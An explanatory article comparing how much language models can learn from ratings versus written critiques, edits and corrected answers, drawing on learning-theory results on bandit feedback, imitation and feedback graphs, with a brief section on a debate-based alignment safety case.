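# Training language models on written critiques, edits and corrected answers instead of ratings

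## What ratings, critiques, edits and corrected answers tell a learner

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a huge body of existing text. They then train it further on feedback about its own answers. A person, a second model or an automatic checker usually gives this feedback as just a number, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. People who judge work can normally also write down what is wrong, change a line, or supply the right answer, and researchers are increasingly trying to train models directly on these critiques, edits and corrected answers.

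The Stanford AI Lab blog post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses a cake to illustrate what a rating leaves out. The judge likes the shavings and the ganache and wants many more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns how well this cake did, but not what to change. With the judge's full comment, the baker could also have ruled out many other cakes. The kinds of feedback differ in how much they reveal about answers nobody has tried yet.

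### A prompt with 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, because each answer has three steps and each step has ten candidates. Each answer has a score between 0 and 1, and the learner cannot see this table of 1,000 scores.

Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible answers, each with a score the learner doesn't know. A rating gives the score of only the answer the learner gave. An edit provides a second answer that should score higher than the original, though it may still be far from the best. A corrected answer provides one good answer. A critique can give information about many more answers. If 100 of the 1,000 answers share the same second step, the critique "the second step is wrong" rules out all 100.

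How much each kind of feedback tells the learner also depends on the scores in the table. If one answer scores 1 and all the others score 0, a corrected answer lets the learner fill in the other 999 cells. If the prompt asks for an essay, many answers are good, so seeing one good essay leaves most cells blank. A critique of the second step rules out 100 answers only if that step is wrong whatever comes before it. If the step is wrong only in combination with the first, the critique rules out the ten answers that share both steps. In either case, the learner has to understand the critique to rule out those answers.

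In learning theory, a policy is the rule a learner uses to choose an answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's policy as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. Under bandit feedback, the learner receives a score only for the answer it gave. The term comes from slot machines, where a gambler who pulls one arm sees what that arm pays and nothing about the others. Under full information, the learner receives or can compute the score of every answer it could have given.

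Regret measures what learning costs. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, write it as

Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[R_t]), summed over the rounds t = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

where R_max is the score of the best answer and E[R_t] is the expected score of the answer that the policy picks in round t. Suppose one answer in the table scores 1 and the rest score 0. A learner that keeps guessing at random loses 0.999 a round, or 999 over 1,000 rounds. A learner that works through the answers in random order, never repeats a failure and then stays with the right answer loses 499.5 on average. A learner that receives full information after its first answer loses at most 1.

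### From verdicts to demonstrations

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of tasks for testing whether software agents can learn from text, uses a classification of feedback from education research. Feedback can be a verdict on current performance, an explanation of past behaviour or a suggestion for future behaviour. Explanations and suggestions can each be positive or negative. In a task where the agent searches connected rooms for treasure, a negative suggestion names a door that the agent should not take next. The classification includes ordinary ratings as a special case, since a sentence can simply state the reward.

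Xu and colleagues analyze four kinds of feedback, including the full demonstration, for a learner that must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps. Their problem has the same form as the 1,000-answer table when exactly one answer is right. The counts below are worst cases for a learner that uses all the information it receives.

| Feedback on a wrong answer | Example | Wrong answers before the right one, at worst |
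|---|---|---|
| Reward | "Wrong." | 999 |
| Explanation of the mistake | "The first wrong step is step 2." | 27 |
| Suggestion | "The first wrong step is step 2. Use candidate 7 there." | 3 |
| Demonstration | "The right answer is 4, 7, 1." | 1 |

The 27 comes from nine wrong candidates at each of three steps. The gap widens with longer answers. With ten steps, a learner given only "wrong" as feedback may fail almost ten billion times, while one shown where the first mistake lies fails at most 90 times. Xu and colleagues prove the general pattern using a formal measure of how much the feedback reveals about the hidden scores.

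Real feedback mixes explanations, suggestions and demonstrations. A critique is an explanation that often includes a suggestion. An edit is a suggestion that someone has already carried out, and a corrected answer is a demonstration.

### Training on ratings, on pairs and on texts

The usual way to train on ratings is a policy gradient. The model writes an answer, receives a score, and shifts its parameters so that the answer becomes more or less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the update as proportional to Ψ · ∇ log π(answer | prompt). The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and the number Ψ expresses how good the answer was. Raw scores make this update noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline such as the average score, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Group relative policy optimization,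 or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It thereby does without the separate model that older methods train to predict rewards. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the resulting weight, called the advantage, for answer i in a group of G as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

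If two answers out of eight are right, GRPO gives each right one a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. It typically applies that weight to every token of the answer, so the sound steps in a wrong answer get the same negative weight as the faulty one.

GRPO fills up to eight cells of the table at a time, and it learns nothing when all eight answers get the same score. Song and colleagues give the probability of this as p^N + (1 − p)^N, for N answers that each succeed with probability p. A learner that guesses blindly among the 1,000 answers has p = 0.001, so more than 99% of its groups of eight produce no update. Ratings are almost useless until a model succeeds fairly often, after which they work well.

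Preference optimization trains on pairs, each made of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. One route fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs a policy gradient on its scores. Direct preference optimization, DPO, aligns a model with preferences without any reinforcement-learning stage, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes. It adjusts the model so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, with both changes measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to prompt x, the quantity it minimizes is

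−log σ( β · [log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where π_ref is the frozen copy, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how firmly the frozen copy holds the model back. An edit supplies such a pair ready-made, with the original as the worse answer. DPO uses only the order of the two, so an edit can be useful without being the best answer available.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt with a finished answer and raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. Developers can train this way directly on a corrected answer, or on an answer that the model revised after reading a critique, provided someone or something checks that the revision is good. Song and colleagues point out that if developers keep only the successful answers, the model learns nothing from the failed ones. The model also learns to imitate everything in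 the text, including habits of phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right.

None of these methods can use a critique directly, because it is neither a number nor an answer. Developers can convert it to a score, have the model revise its answer and train on the revision, or train the model to match a copy of itself that has read the critique (self-distillation). Converting it to a score is the easiest option but loses the most information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes three problems with scores: they hold far less than the text, the choice of score for a given comment can be arbitrary, and scales differ from task to task. Many AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, but training then uses only the score.

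### One bit per answer

Advocates of richer feedback often put their case in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *STRIDE* (2026) contains a formal version of the argument. If R is the reward and Z is the guidance that the learner needs, then

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R).

The reward can carry no more information about the guidance than the reward's entropy, which is at most one bit for a pass or fail. Answers with quite different faults all receive 0, so the learner cannot distinguish them.

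A pass-or-fail verdict can convey at most one bit. Suppose the learner starts with 1,000 equally likely answers, exactly one of which is right. Its first answer will almost certainly fail, so the verdict conveys only about 0.011 bits on average. The position of the first wrong step conveys about 0.52 bits on average, more than 40 times as much. Adding the right candidate for that step brings the total to 3.7 bits, and the complete right answer conveys just under 10.

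*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. It estimates that supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a fixed amount per answer. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which at one bit per answer comes to 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for that model had about 3 million parameters, and it learned as well from rewards as the full model did. In supervised training on larger datasets, small add-ons fell behind. These results fit the argument, although 320,000 bits is an upper limit on what the run could have conveyed, and nobody measured how much information the model absorbed.

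The Stanford post reports a gain from richer feedback in a search for drug molecules. A language model proposed molecules and revised them after reading a list of their chemical properties. On average, it needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method built for the purpose. The feedback stayed in the prompt and the model's weights never changed, so the result is more about search than training. The model's existing knowledge of chemistry probably accounts for part of the gain.

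The same post argues that giving a number at every step would not remove the bottleneck, since a number does not explain what went wrong or how to fix it. The argument is right about the fix but less convincing about what went wrong. Words are a convenient way to convey more information, but a few well-placed numbers sometimes do it better. In the 1,000-answer table, a separate pass or fail for each step would let the learner search all three steps at once and finish after at most nine wrong answers, compared with 27 for the sentence that names the first mistake.

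A more basic problem with counting bits is that a message's length caps the information in it but does not measure how much of that information is useful. A critic can rephrase "the second step is wrong" in a hundred words, and the longer version rules out the same 100 answers. Conversely, a single bit that picks between a perfect answer and a poor one may be all the learner needs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning on language models often brings large gains within as few as ten updates. It also does better than repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, although fine-tuning receives a signal on every token. The essay's explanation is that most of the bits in next-token prediction are irrelevant to the task, while the few bits in a reward all concern success.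 The author accepts that a reward still provides too few bits when the model is far from being able to do the task. The essay offers no measurements, but the same caution applies to critiques, which may be full of remarks on tone and layout.

Experiments with random rewards give further reason not to treat a gain in accuracy as proof that the feedback carried information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at random, regardless of whether their answers were correct. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2 still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on held-out problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23%. Average gains in a related experiment were much smaller, between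 0.6 and 13.7 percentage points, and depended heavily on which version of the model they trained. Their explanation is that the model could already do much of the task, and some random updates happened to make that ability easier to use.

A model trained on critiques may improve because of their content or merely because it got more practice on the right kind of problem. A fair test must compare it with a second model trained on the same prompts with empty or shuffled critiques.

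### Low stakes and total error

The speed of learning also matters for overseeing AI systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might argue that a highly capable research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. The argument relies on Paul Christiano's notion of a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. The developer keeps checking the agent's work and retraining the agent while it is in use. A single bad answer is then tolerable, and the argument depends on the total error over time, which regret measures.

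Buhl and colleagues note that, with a perfect training objective, a system could come within O(ρk√T) of the total value that an aligned system would achieve over T decisions. Here ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose, and k is the delay before the next retraining. Because this bound grows with √T, a hundred times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

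That expression leaves out the number of answers the agent could have given, K, whose effect on regret depends on the kind of feedback. In the standard worst-case results of online learning, regret grows like √(T log K) under full information and like √(TK) under bandit feedback. For the 1,000-answer table, the factors that depend on K are about 2.6 and 32. For an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10^470. The full-information factor is then about 33, but the bandit factor is so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful. Actual models still learn from ratings, because earlier training has concentrated their probability on a few sensible answers and because an update for one answer also shifts similar ones. These are reasons to expect good results in practice, but they do not restore the guarantee that a safety case of this kind needs.

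Faster learning would not solve the other half of the problem. Buhl and colleagues extend the bound to imperfect training, giving O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases in which the trained system still errs. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on loss per decision never falls below a fixed level. They expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training but worry about systematic ones, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. In their scheme, a rival AI in a debate provides the criticism, which informs a judge whose verdict becomes the reward. Training on the criticism itself removes the judge's step and makes a mistake more damaging. A wrong rating corrupts one cell of the table, whereas a critic who wrongly faults a sound second step rules out 100 answers, including the right one.

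## Theorems on being shown the right answer instead of a verdict

Learning theorists' most complete results on how much bandit feedback hinders learning are for multiclass prediction, where a learner receives inputs one at a time and must choose one of k labels for each. If every input has exactly one right label, revealing that label gives the learner full information, since all the others must score 0. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare three kinds of feedback: one right label, one right label plus a verdict on the learner's own choice, and the whole set of right labels. All three are equivalent when each input has only one right label.

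On a single prompt with 1,000 possible answers, a learner given only verdicts can fail 999 times, while one shown the right answer after each attempt fails at most once. The gap grows with the number of prompts. If there are 50 such prompts, and the right answer to one gives no clue to the others, the learner shown the right answers fails at most 50 times, and a deterministic learner given only verdicts can fail 49,950 times. Guessing at random can at most halve that number. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2018) gives a lower bound of 24,975 expected failures in the worst case.

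### The price of bandit feedback

Prompts usually have something in common, which theorists describe with a hypothesis class, a set of rules that each assign a label to every input. Suppose the class has a million hypotheses and one of them is always right. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, and guesses the most common label among them. If it is shown the right label after a mistake, it can cross off at least half the list, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. If it is told only that its guess was wrong, it can cross off just the hypotheses that agreed with the guess. With 1,000 possible labels, that may be as little as a thousandth of the list, so this strategy guarantees only that the learner makes no more than about 13,800 mistakes.

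The general theorems replace the size of the class with its Littlestone dimension, d, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when it sees every right label. Daniely and Halbertal define the price of bandit information as the ratio between the error rates under bandit feedback and under full information. They prove that if the class contains a perfect hypothesis, the price is at most 8k log k, where k is the number of labels, and that for some classes it is at least (k − 1)/2. With 1,000 labels, the worst-case price is therefore between about 500 and 55,000.

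When no hypothesis is perfect, the penalty for seeing only verdicts instead of right answers falls to a factor of roughly √k in regret, or 32 for 1,000 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret in this case grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, so making up for a factor of 32 takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

The factor of k arises because the verdict reveals the right label only when the learner guesses it. A learner that guesses uniformly at random among k labels therefore needs k guesses on average to get one labelled example.

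In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) removed the remaining logarithm for learners that may randomize. For these learners, getting a verdict instead of the right answer multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor at most proportional to k, whereas for deterministic learners the factor can be as high as k log k. The randomized result is closer to the situation of language models, which normally sample their answers.

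Their proof turns a learner that needs to see right labels into one that manages with verdicts:

1. Start with a single copy of the best full-information learner.
2. Whenever a copy's prediction conflicts with the verdict, split it into k copies. Each one assumes a different right label for that input and carries on.
3. Stop splitting a copy once its line has split d times, which leaves at most k^d copies.
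4. Treat the copies as advisers and combine their predictions with a method designed for bandit feedback.

One copy has always assumed the right label. It behaves exactly like the full-information learner, so its predictions conflict with the verdicts at most d times. Filmus and colleagues show that a learner can combine n advisers with a number of mistakes proportional to k(log_k n + r), where r is the number of conflicts of the best adviser. Here log_k n and r are both at most d, so the total is proportional to kd. With 1,000 labels and d = 3, there may be a billion copies, but they add only 3 to the sum in brackets. This is not a practical way to train a model, but it shows that guessing the missing labels multiplies the number of mistakes by at most a factor proportional to k.

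### When verdicts are almost as good

For small hypothesis classes, the price can nearly vanish. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, show that the best achievable regret over T rounds, for a finite class H and K labels, is of order

min{ |H| + √T, √(K·T·log|H|) },

up to logarithmic factors. The term √T is roughly what a learner with full information would pay anyway. A learner with a small class pays an additional one-off cost of about |H|, and the number of labels drops out.

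With 1,000 labels and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a class of 500 hypotheses gives a regret of about 1,500, compared with 1,000 under full information. Over 100 million rounds the figures are 10,500 and 10,000, so the extra 500 hardly matters. Once the class has more than about √(KT) hypotheses, which is some 31,600 for a million rounds, the second expression is the smaller one, and bandit feedback multiplies regret by the full factor of √K.

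The saving in the small case comes from sparsity. Only one of the K labels is right, so a verdict of "right" determines all K scores. Standard bandit algorithms can't take advantage of this sparsity, because a rare success on an unlikely label makes their estimates swing sharply. Erez and colleagues add a penalty that damps these swings, and this penalty introduces the |H| term.

Neither condition for the saving fits language well. A model with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32 billion) policies, far too many for the small regime. Sparsity also fails when many answers are acceptable. With s right labels per input, √T becomes √(sT), so if 300 of the 1,000 labels are right, the term is more than half of the full √(KT).

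### Imitating right answers

Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers minimizes the log loss, which means choosing the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze this method for a learner that imitates an expert and never sees a score. If the expert always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the expert's policy belongs to the class Π from which the learner chooses, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by no more than

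8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the highest possible score and n is the number of demonstrations.

The number of possible answers doesn't appear in this bound. Each demonstration tests every policy in the class, since every policy assigned that answer a probability in advance. A policy that differs substantially from the expert's will sometimes fit the data better by chance, but the probability of this shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. Any of the |Π| policies could fit better by chance, and a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π| is enough to make it unlikely that any of them does. For a million policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,800 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 0.05, whether each prompt has ten possible answers or 10^470.

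The number of answers can still matter through the size of the class. If the class contains every way of assigning one of 1,000 answers to each of 50 prompts, log|Π| is 50 × log 1,000, or about 345, which grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

Earlier analyses of imitation multiplied the error bound by an extra factor, the number of steps, on the reasoning that one early slip takes the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated. For an answer of 100 tokens, that made the bound 100 times larger. Foster and colleagues remove the factor by comparing whole answers instead of single steps. The improvement holds for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Results with small language models were broadly similar but less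 clear-cut.

The bound is more useful for explaining how learning scales than for predicting how much data a real model needs. According to the bound, the model with a billion parameters would need about 3.5 trillion demonstrations to reach a shortfall of 0.05. Fine-tuning works with far fewer, presumably because pretraining has already ruled out nearly all of those policies.

When experts vary their answers, the bound gains a term that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The size of this term depends on how much the quality of their answers varies, so it is zero if they only switch between equally good answers. But the policy class must then contain a policy that matches how often the experts give each answer, which is hard to ensure when a prompt has many good answers.

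### When many answers are right

When a prompt has many acceptable answers, a corrected answer shows the learner one of them but not whether other answers are acceptable too. This gap does no harm on that prompt, because the learner can repeat the answer it saw. It matters on the next prompt, where the learner has to know which features made the answer acceptable and which only reflected the writer's taste.

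Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show that training on log loss can fail when prompts have many right answers. They assume that the standard of correctness comes from a small known class, but let the demonstrator choose among right answers in any way. Suppose each of 50 prompts has ten right answers. Even if a demonstrator picks evenly from some subset of them for each prompt, there are more than 10^150 possible demonstrators who are always right. The log of that number grows with every new prompt, so the bound for imitation isn't useful here. A learner that minimizes log loss can fit the demonstrator's preferences among right answers and still fail on new prompts.

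A different learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional only to the log of the number of candidate standards, however many answers are right. It gives each standard a starting weight of 1 and chooses the answer whose supporting standards have the most total weight. It then sees a right answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was right. It drops every standard that rejects the answer shown, and doubles the weight of every standard that accepts that answer but rejects the learner's. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the one shown. The true standard is never dropped, and its weight doubles with each mistake, so with a million standards the learner can make at most 19 mistakes.

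That is as good as the guarantee for a single right answer, but it depends on the class of standards being finite. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) also consider infinite classes and find that one verdict can be more useful than any number of correct demonstrations. Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two kinds of standard. Under an ordinary standard, A is right for every prompt, and so is either B or C, depending on the prompt. Under a single exceptional standard, B and C are always right and A never is.

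A learner with bandit feedback can try A once, then always answer A if it passes and B if it fails. If the learner instead sees only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never writes A, the Bs and Cs it sees fit both kinds of standard equally well. On a new prompt, A is always wrong under the exceptional standard, while a blind choice between B and C is wrong half the time under an ordinary one. At best, the learner can mix its answers so that it fails a third of the time in either case, however many demonstrations it sees.

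More generally, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations only if a learner could also find answers that satisfy several of its standards at once. This is because a demonstrator may give only answers that all those standards accept, in which case the data can't show which standard is correct. Even when a class is learnable, it may require many demonstrations. If each prompt has at most ℓ right answers, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as 1/ε^ℓ to bring the error rate down to ε, whereas the number of complete sets of right answers needs to grow only as about 1/ε. With up to five right answers per prompt, halving the error can then take 32 times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many complete sets. Only the worst classes need this many demonstrations, and others of similar complexity need only about 1/ε.

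How far these worst cases apply to language models depends on the task. A proof checker applies a fairly simple standard to an enormous number of possible proofs, which is close to the setting Joshi and colleagues study. The standard for a good essay is much harder to define, and essay writers avoid whole styles that would have been acceptable. A learner who sees only these writers' essays can't tell whether those styles are wrong or just unpopular.

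The guarantees are weaker still if no hypothesis in the class fits the task exactly. Pour and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three answers and three hypotheses, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. In each round the learner is shown one right answer, drawn evenly from the three. At least one answer, say A, must make up a third or more of the learner's choices. Suppose that B and C are both right and A is wrong whenever B or C is shown, and that only A is right when A is shown. The hypothesis that accepts B and C is then wrong in a third of the rounds, while the learner is wrong in at least four ninths. Over 9,000 rounds the learner makes at least 1,000 more mistakes than the best hypothesis, and the gap keeps growing. The learner can't correct itself, because the answers it is shown would be drawn the same way if B or C took the place of A.

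If the learner saw every right answer each time, its expected regret in this example would stay below 1.6 however long it went on. Showing it one right answer plus a verdict on its own answer also prevents the steady losses, and reduces regret to the order of √(T log T) for any fixed class with a finite mistake bound. Anyone who writes a corrected answer has usually judged the original first, so recording that judgement takes little extra work. However, the bound for this combination again depends on the number of possible answers, which the bound for seeing every right answer does not.

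Corrections can also be wrong. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study how many demonstrations a learner needs to score within ε of a demonstrator of any quality. If the learner returns one answer, the number can grow as 1/ε². In their simplest example, only one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to identify the right answer and come within one percentage point of the demonstrator. A learner that may return both answers, and is scored on the better one, needs no demonstrations in this example. In general, allowing two or more answers reduces the growth to 1/ε. This helps systems whose answers go through a reliable checker, but not a chatbot that must give a single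 reply.

### Measuring the middle ground

Most feedback on language reveals the scores of more than one possible answer but far fewer than all of them. *From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) introduced what is now called a feedback graph to describe such cases. Each possible answer is a point, and an arrow from one answer to another means that giving the first reveals the score of the second. The paper's example is online advertising, where a click on an ad for a holiday in Hawaii is good evidence about a similar holiday ad but not about one for running shoes. Each point has an arrow only to itself under bandit feedback, and has arrows to itself and every other point under full information.

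The best achievable regret depends on the independence number α, the size of the largest set of answers in which none reveals the score of another. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) proves that if every answer reveals at least its own score, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order √(αT) for large enough T, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 answers, α is 1,000 under bandit feedback and 1 under full information.

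If the answers fall into separate groups, and giving one answer reveals the scores of its whole group, the result is sharper. Chen, He and Zhang (2023), in *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that regret is then proportional to √(T · Σ log(m_i + 1)), where m_i is the number of answers in group i. For 1,000 answers the formula gives these values:

| How the 1,000 answers are grouped | Σ log(m_i + 1) | Factor multiplying √T |
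|---|---|---|
| 1,000 groups of 1 (bandit feedback) | 693 | 26.3 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 240 | 15.5 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 46 | 6.8 |
| 1 group of 1,000 (full information) | 6.9 | 2.6 |

The middle column is proportional to the number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss. Compared with full information, feedback that covers 100 answers at a time takes about seven times as many rounds, and bandit feedback takes about 100 times as many.

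Showing the learner a corrected answer barely improves the bound for such a graph. Suppose the learner always sees its own score and the score of one fixed reference answer. Trying one of the other 999 answers still gives no information about the remaining 998, so α is 999 and the bound is hardly better than with bandit feedback. If the learner sees the reference answer's score but not its own, it never sees the scores of those 999 answers. Alon and colleagues prove that regret then grows in proportion to T, as it does in the three-answer example when a verdict is missing. This analysis understates the value of corrected answers in one respect. The graph represents which scores the learner sees, but not the fact that the corrected answer is known to be right and therefore safe to repeat.

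Having one very informative answer isn't enough either. In what Alon and colleagues call the loopy star, every answer reveals its own score and one special answer reveals all of them. With 1,000 answers, α is again 999. The learner could give the special answer in every round, but if that answer scores badly, the learner gets a bad score each time it sees all the scores. Regret falls substantially only if the answers the learner would want to give anyway are informative.

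Critiques are closer to the grouped case, since one remark can settle many answers at once. The match is imperfect because the standard theorems assume that the learner knows beforehand which scores each answer will reveal. Mannor and Shamir let the graph change from round to round and accept noisy estimates in place of exact scores, but they too assume that the learner knows the arrows in advance. How many answers a critique settles depends on what turns out to be wrong. Learning that the second step is wrong settles the 100 answers that share it, while learning that the step is sound settles none of them.

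## Theorems on learning from sentences about an answer

Feedback graphs don't quite fit critiques, because the learner can't know in advance what a critic will write. Xu and colleagues instead treat a comment as evidence about how the task works, and ask how many possible accounts of the task it rules out. Their theorems cover a learner that repeatedly attempts the same problem and reads a comment after each attempt. For a language model, this means keeping past attempts and comments in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

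### Hypotheses and the verifier

In each round, the learner gives an answer and receives feedback as text. It never sees the answer's score, although its regret depends on that score.

A hypothesis, written η, connects the text to the scores. It is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the score r_η(a) of every answer a and the feedback each answer would receive. For a film recommender, it might describe which genres and decades a user likes. The 1,000-answer table with one right answer has 1,000 hypotheses, one for each answer that could be right.

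A verifier then checks whether a hypothesis η is consistent with the feedback o on an answer a. It returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η), which is 0 if they are consistent and otherwise at most 1. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads or tails and reads "match" or "miss". If it guesses heads and reads "match", the verifier gives a loss of 1 to the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads, and 0 to the other two. This verifier cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.5, because both outcomes are possible under either. The learner doesn't need to distinguish them here, because tails is at least as good a guess as heads under all three hypotheses.

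The theorems rest on three assumptions:

1. The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how each answer would score.
2. The learner has access to a verifier.
3. The feedback is unbiased. For every answer a, the true hypothesis η* fits the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other hypothesis η, so that E[ℓ(a, O, η*)] ≤ E[ℓ(a, O, η)].

The first assumption is hard to satisfy for open-ended tasks. A hypothesis about an essay prompt would have to contain the reader's entire standard for judging essays, and one of the candidate hypotheses would have to be correct about that standard. But the learner needs only the verifier's judgement of whether a standard fits the comments, and does not need to know how the standard produces them.

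"Unbiased" is a technical term here, meaning that no hypothesis fits the feedback better on average than the true one. Unbiased feedback need not be fair or balanced. Suppose a critic has to name the first wrong step in an answer, and the verifier looks only at which step the critic names. A critic who calls every answer dreadful but always names that step correctly is unbiased. So is one who misidentifies the step at random one time in ten. A critic who dislikes a sound second step and faults it six times out of ten is biased, because a false hypothesis then fits better than the true one. If the critic writes "interesting" under every answer, all hypotheses fit equally well, so the feedback is unbiased, but the learner can't learn anything from it.

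If the true hypothesis can have an average loss up to Δ above the lowest possible, Xu and colleagues' regret bound gains a term of order √Δ per round, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An error of 0.01 in the verifier can therefore add about 0.1 to the regret in every round, before constants. An error of up to δ in the learner's estimate of how answers score under a hypothesis adds a further term of order δ per round.

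### How long new answers can surprise the learner

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 for learners that see scores. It is the length of the longest sequence of answers in which each answer could still surprise a learner that knows the scores of all the earlier ones. Formally, an answer a is ε-independent of earlier answers a_1, …, a_n if the class of possible score functions contains two functions r and r′ with

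Σ (r(a_i) − r′(a_i))² ≤ ε², but |r(a) − r′(a)| > ε.

An answer is independent of earlier ones if two possible scoring functions nearly agree on all the earlier answers but differ on this one. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every answer is independent of those before it, at some tolerance no smaller than ε. In the 1,000-answer table with one right answer, it is 999. After 998 failures, either of the two remaining answers could be right, so the learner can't predict the next score. If that attempt also fails, the learner knows that the last answer is right without trying it.

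Xu and colleagues change the first half of the condition and keep the second. In their transfer eluder dimension, the learner has read comments on the earlier answers instead of seeing their scores. An answer a is ε-transfer independent of a_1, …, a_n if there are two hypotheses η and η′ with

Σ (E[ℓ(a_i, O, η)] − ℓ_min(a_i)) ≤ ε², but |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

Here O is the feedback the learner would read if η′ were true, and ℓ_min(a_i) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. In words, η fits the feedback almost as well as any hypothesis can, even though η′ produced it, and η and η′ still give the next answer different scores. The transfer eluder dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of such answers. It is small when feedback on a few answers determines the scores of all the others.

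### Five steps with ten candidates each

Xu and colleagues calculate this measure for the four kinds of feedback on a hidden chain of reasoning steps. Five steps with ten candidates each give 100,000 possible answers. The table shows the measure alongside the number of wrong answers, counted directly as in the three-step example.

| Feedback | Order for L steps with n candidates each | With L = 5, n = 10 | Wrong answers, at worst |
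|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole answer | n^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Place of the first mistake | nL | 50 | 45 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 | 5 |
| Full solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third columns give orders of growth and omit constants, so the difference between 50 and 45 has no significance.

The figure of 50 comes from grouping wrong answers by the place of their first mistake. If the learner reads that the first mistake in an answer is candidate 3 at step 2, then every other answer with candidate 3 at step 2 must also score 0, so none of them can surprise the learner. A sequence of surprising answers can therefore contain at most ten whose first mistake is at step 2, and at most ten for each of the other four steps. Adding the right answer gives an upper limit of 51. Corrections work faster because each one adds at least one step to the part of the solution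 the learner knows, which can happen only five times.

In another example from the same paper, the answer is a string of zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit right or wrong. If the learner is told only whether a whole 20-digit string is right, it may have to try about a million strings. With a mark for each digit, the transfer eluder dimension is 1, because the learner can correct its first attempt by flipping every digit marked wrong.

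### When comments are no harder to learn from than scores

Under one condition, Xu and colleagues prove that replacing scores with comments never increases the measure. They call feedback discriminative if there is a constant C such that, for every answer a and every hypothesis η′,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · E[ℓ(a, O, η′) − ℓ_min(a)],

where the feedback comes from hypothesis η. Whenever two hypotheses disagree about the score of an answer, the comment on that answer must help the verifier tell them apart. A comment that includes the score meets this condition, whatever else it contains.

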